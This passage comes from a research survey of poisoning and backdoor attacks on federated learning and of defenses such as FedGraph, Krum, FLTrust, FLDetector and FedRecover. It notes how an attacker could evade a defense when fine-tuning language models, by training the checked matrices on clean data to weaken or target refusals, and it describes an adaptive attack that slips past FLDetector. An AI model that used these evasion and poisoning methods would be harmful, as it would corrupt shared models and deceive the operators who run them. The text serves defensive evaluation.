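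Tao and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows the defense. Because clients train the second pair of matrices themselves, such an attacker could alter a client's software to train that pair on clean data and the real pair on harmful data. The attacker could also exploit the fact that the classifier uses only the first layer. The classifier's training examples differed from the attack's but came from the same four datasets, so the tests don't show whether it would recognize other attacks, such as selective refusal. It also needs retraining for each base model, and all clients have to start from the same random LoRA values used for its training data.

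*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for malicious clients whose updates are too similar to each other. The server links two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates is above 0.8. It then groups clients by their number of links and their position in the resulting network, and discards those outside the main group. In tests with ten clients, up to four of them malicious, this method identified clients correctly 95.5 percent of the time and wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of honest ones.

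The abstract says that FedGraph reduced attack success to below 10 percent, but the results include exceptions. On LLaMA, for example, an attack meant to weaken refusals of harmful requests still succeeded 21 percent of the time, and one that induced refusals succeeded 18 percent of the time. Both rates are still far below the 57 and 76 percent that the same attacks reached with averaging. The five attacks in this comparison all predate FedGraph. FedGraph's premise also conflicts with the finding by Ye and colleagues that malicious updates did not form a group, so it may work better against clients who share a trigger phrase than against clients who train on different harmful answers.

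### How close the tests are to real systems

All of these experiments are simulations, most with ten clients and models of 6 to 8 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues also tried 50 and 100 clients, but kept 30 percent of them malicious. They cite software from Nvidia and the company FedML for federated fine-tuning of language models. This software is evidence of commercial interest, but it doesn't show that a service with real users is exposed to these attacks.

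The results apply most directly to a small group of organizations. If ten companies trained an assistant together, one dishonest member would be 10 percent of the clients, a share that was enough to induce selective refusal in these experiments. In a large phone network, an attacker might control only 0.01 percent of clients, and none of the experiments tested so small a share.

An organization can also test the finished assistant before releasing it. A standard set of harmful requests would probably reveal whether the assistant had stopped refusing them, as it did in the attack by Ye and colleagues. Selective refusal is harder to find this way because the testers would have to ask about the targeted topic or pose as a member of the targeted group.

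## The defenses and attacks tested side by side

Papers that introduce a defense differ in the datasets, attacks and competing defenses they use, which makes their results hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran 15 attacks against 17 defenses in a single program, FLPoison. They tested each pair on CIFAR-10 and the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, with similar and heterogeneous data across clients, and with both FedSGD and a version of FedAvg, for a total of 2,040 combinations.

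Eight of the attacks are untargeted, and the other seven are targeted, mostly backdoors. The table gives the average accuracy under the untargeted attacks and the average attack success rate of the targeted ones, for plain averaging and nine of the defenses:

| Rule | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, digits | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
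| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Bucketing | 38.5% | 41.1% | 81.2% | 63.1% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

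Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95.1 percent on digits and 71.2 percent on CIFAR-10. FLTrust's accuracy stayed close to both figures, helped by server data from the same distribution as the clients' data. But targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded against it 46.3 percent of the time, while backdoors in FLTrust's original tests succeeded on at most 3 percent of inputs. Krum was less accurate than plain averaging on digits but stopped far more targeted attacks.

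Bucketing did worse than no defense. Zhang and colleagues combined it with Krum, and that combination loses its guarantee once more than an eighth of the clients are malicious, even with buckets of two.

Heterogeneous data weakened every defense against untargeted attacks. FLTrust averaged about 80 percent accuracy over the two datasets, and the next best rules about 66 percent. When Zhang and colleagues raised the malicious share from 10 to 48 percent on the digit dataset, accuracy fell by about 35 percent under Krum and 20 percent under FLAME, but only about 1 percent under FLTrust and DnC. At the highest share, 24 of the 50 clients were malicious, one more than Krum's condition 2f + 2 < n allows. DnC took 735 times as long as averaging, while Krum, the median and similar rules took 15 to 53 times as long.

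### Why random noise looked as strong as a designed attack

On CIFAR-10, clients that sent random noise lowered accuracy to 50.3 percent, averaged over the rules. Sign flipping, in which clients reverse their honest updates, lowered it to 54.2 percent. The attack by Fang and colleagues lowered it to 50.5 percent, but takes 97 times as long as normal training because it searches for an update that Krum will accept. The attack from *A Little Is Enough* hardly lowered accuracy, leaving it at 70.1 percent.

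Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise is hard to recognize late in training, when honest updates look increasingly like random noise. They also found that the formula for z in *A Little Is Enough* gives too small a shift on CIFAR-10. They used only the version of Fang's attack designed for Krum, so they did not test most of the defenses against an attack designed for them.

The averages are also misleading. Suppose noise lowers accuracy to 10 percent under four rules and leaves it unchanged at 70 percent under six others, while a designed attack lowers it to 50 percent under all ten. Noise then looks stronger, with an average of 46 percent, but it does no harm to a server that uses one of the six.

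Averaging over attacks hides weaknesses in the same way. A rule that keeps 90 percent accuracy under seven attacks and 10 percent under the eighth averages 80 percent. It would rank above a rule that keeps 75 percent under all eight, although an attacker who knew the first rule would choose the eighth attack. Fenaux and colleagues make a similar point about backdoors. Tests with ordinary attackers help estimate how a defense would do against an average opponent, but they are little help in estimating how it would do against the worst one.

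### Six weaknesses in published tests

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defenses from leading venues and identified six common weaknesses in how researchers test them:

| Weakness | How common | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Easy data | about 30% used only handwritten digits | attacks do little harm on such data anyway |
| Similar data on every client | about 50% | malicious updates stand out more |
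| Slow training | about 40% used FedSGD | attackers have more rounds in which to do damage |
| Small systems | only 24% tested a cross-device system | costs and realistic attacker shares change with scale |
| Naive attacks | about 40% | noise or flipped labels don't adapt to the rule |
| Overall accuracy only | only 4% looked at individual clients | the model may fail some clients or classes |

Slow training with FedSGD makes attacks look more harmful than they would be in a system that uses FedAvg. In an earlier study with FedSGD, Fang's attack lowered accuracy on digits from 96 to 81 percent over 2,000 rounds. Khan and colleagues used FedAvg and needed only 50 rounds, and the attack lowered accuracy from 98 to 96 percent.

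Naive attacks are still common. *TinyGuard* (2026) tested different settings using only handwritten digits and sign flipping. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) proposes a defense for banks and hospitals. In its test, which it calls a "standard, strong robustness test", five of 20 clients reversed and doubled their updates. But if the honest clients all send about the same update, the plain average is (15 − 5 × 2)/20, or a quarter of that update, so even an undefended model would keep moving in the right direction, only more slowly.

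### Three defenses tested again

Khan and colleagues then repeated tests of three defenses under harder conditions. Against Fang's attack with 20 percent of clients malicious, the trimmed mean lost less than 1 percent of its accuracy on digits according to one passage, or about 2 points according to another. It would have looked nearly immune if tested only on digits, but it lost as much as 50 percent on CIFAR-10.

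The way researchers divide the data among clients also affects how much an attack lowers accuracy. One common method, from the paper by Fang and colleagues, sorts clients into groups that each favor one class, so clients in the same group have similar data. Another draws a different random mix of classes for each client from a Dirichlet distribution. On clothing images, with the most uneven version of each method, the trimmed mean reached 84 percent accuracy with the first and 86 percent with the second when there was no attack. Under Fang's attack, accuracy was 75 percent with the first method but only 59 percent with the second. A stronger attack by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr reduced accuracy with the second method to 51 percent.

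**FLDetector** tries to identify malicious clients by predicting what each one will send:

predicted Δ_i(t) = Δ_i(t − 1) + H·(w_t − w_(t−1))

Here t is the round and H is an estimate of how updates change as the global model moves. Over several rounds, the server records how far each client's updates are from the predictions. If the clients fall into two groups, it removes the group with the larger prediction errors and restarts training.

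When Khan and colleagues added slight noise to the data, FLDetector still found every attacker on the digit and clothing image datasets, with no false alarms. On FEMNIST it missed every attacker, because honest updates there differ too much for malicious ones to stand out.

They also designed an adaptive attack in which malicious clients estimate the update the server predicts for them, then add a harmful change about as large as an ordinary prediction error. FLDetector again missed every attacker on FEMNIST, and on digits it missed all of them in seven of eight tests. With FedSGD and 20 malicious clients out of 100, it also flagged 45 percent of the honest clients on digits. Removing those 36 clients would raise the attackers' share from 20 to 31 percent.

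**FedRecover** repairs a poisoned model after the server has identified the attackers. The server stores every update during training, then retrains without the malicious clients, estimating most of the honest updates from its records and only occasionally asking clients for new ones. On digits, this raised accuracy from 80 percent after the attack to 91 percent, close to the original 92. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the repaired models were 11 and 19 points less accurate than models never attacked.

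In one test, retraining from scratch reached about 80 percent accuracy, while FedRecover reached about 76 percent with the same number of new updates. FedRecover needed about 200 gigabytes of storage for 1,000 rounds on a digit-recognition task. When the server misclassified 30 percent of honest clients and 30 percent of malicious ones, accuracy recovered to only 67 percent, compared with 82 percent without an attack. Both FLDetector and FedRecover need a history of each client's updates, so neither suits a network of phones.

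Overall accuracy understated the damage when the classes were imbalanced. Khan and colleagues removed 90 percent of the training images from nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes and attacked the trimmed mean again. The model's overall accuracy was 48 percent, higher than the 43 percent it reached under attack with balanced data. But the one common class dominated that figure, and the model's average accuracy across the ten classes was only 27 percent.

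### Benchmarks from 2026

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests exaggerate the danger of poisoning. In their own tests, the attacker controlled 1 to 10 of the 100 clients, and the server picked ten clients at random each round. Devices differed in speed and could lose their connection. Malicious clients could not scale up their updates.

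Under these conditions, several backdoors still worked well on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets. On the tabular dataset Texas100, the edge-case backdoor remained effective, but Neurotoxin and model replacement, which depends on scaling, were much weaker. Adding malicious clients did not always make an attack stronger. On the Purchase shopping records, one backdoor reached a high success rate at a particular share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed there, which an operator would notice.

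Chen and colleagues used only plain averaging and left out results for untargeted attacks, so their findings are evidence about how large the threat is, not about which defense is best. They also listed 14 software platforms for federated learning and found robust rules in only three, all of which offer Krum.

In November 2026, *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang) tested defenses again while examining the distributed backdoor attack, in which each malicious client trains on one piece of a trigger. Earlier work had compared several attackers who each used one piece with a single attacker who used the whole trigger. In 875 training runs, Lian and colleagues found that the extra attackers explained most of the difference. Adding attackers raised the attack success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average, while splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed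 it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points once both attacks were tuned equally.

With four malicious clients out of 100, Multi-Krum, FLTrust and FLAME all kept the backdoor's success rate below 3 percent on the digit and clothing datasets. On CIFAR-10, the whole trigger worked 9.4 percent of the time under Multi-Krum, 20.6 percent under FLTrust and 27.7 percent under FLAME. FLPoison, by contrast, ranked FLAME well ahead of FLTrust on that dataset. The two tests used different attacks and attacker shares, so both rankings could be correct, but they may not hold for a different system.

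Programming errors can also distort such comparisons. Lian and colleagues' first program mishandled one kind of network statistic, which made the defenses fail on CIFAR-10, so they repeated those runs. Dao and colleagues list implementation errors among the reasons published results on backdoors are unreliable.

### What a convincing test needs

Researchers should first show that the attack works against plain averaging on the same data. If the attack fails there, the defense may have contributed nothing. They should also run the defense without an attack to find out how much it harms honest clients.

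The attackers should know the defense's rule and its settings, and design their updates to get past it. The test should also include noise and sign flipping, since some defenses fail even against those. Each defense should be judged by its worst result. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) reports the worst case over six attacks and also tests the effect of the server overestimating the number of attackers. The worst case over six attacks is a better measure than an average, but it is still easier to pass than an attack designed for the rule.

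Attacks also need equal tuning. Lian and colleagues first chose the malicious clients' training time to suit the whole trigger, and the split trigger trailed by up to 56.1 points on simple images. The gap disappeared when each attack used its own best setting. Tests should also vary honest clients' settings, because Lachnit and Karame found that these clients' learning rates matter.

The number of attackers and how they take part should match the system the defense is meant for, such as a phone network or a group of hospitals. Researchers should count how many malicious updates reached the server and how many the defense accepted.

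Evaluations need more than a single score at the end of training. Chen and colleagues average the results over the last tenth of the rounds and report how much they fluctuate. After a backdoor attack, training should continue with only honest clients to measure how long the backdoor lasts. If the backdoor's trigger is split into pieces, tests should also try each piece alone. Lian and colleagues found that the best single piece typically worked 86 percent as often as the whole trigger, yet none of 15 earlier papers that used the attack had checked this. Reporting accuracy for each client and class would show whether a defense protects the majority by making the model less accurate for people with unusual data.

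Researchers need to repeat each test with different random choices. Split-trigger attacks often either succeed or fail completely, so the average may not match any single run. Lian and colleagues used five runs per setting, but even if two attacks are equally strong, one will do better in all five runs about one time in 16.
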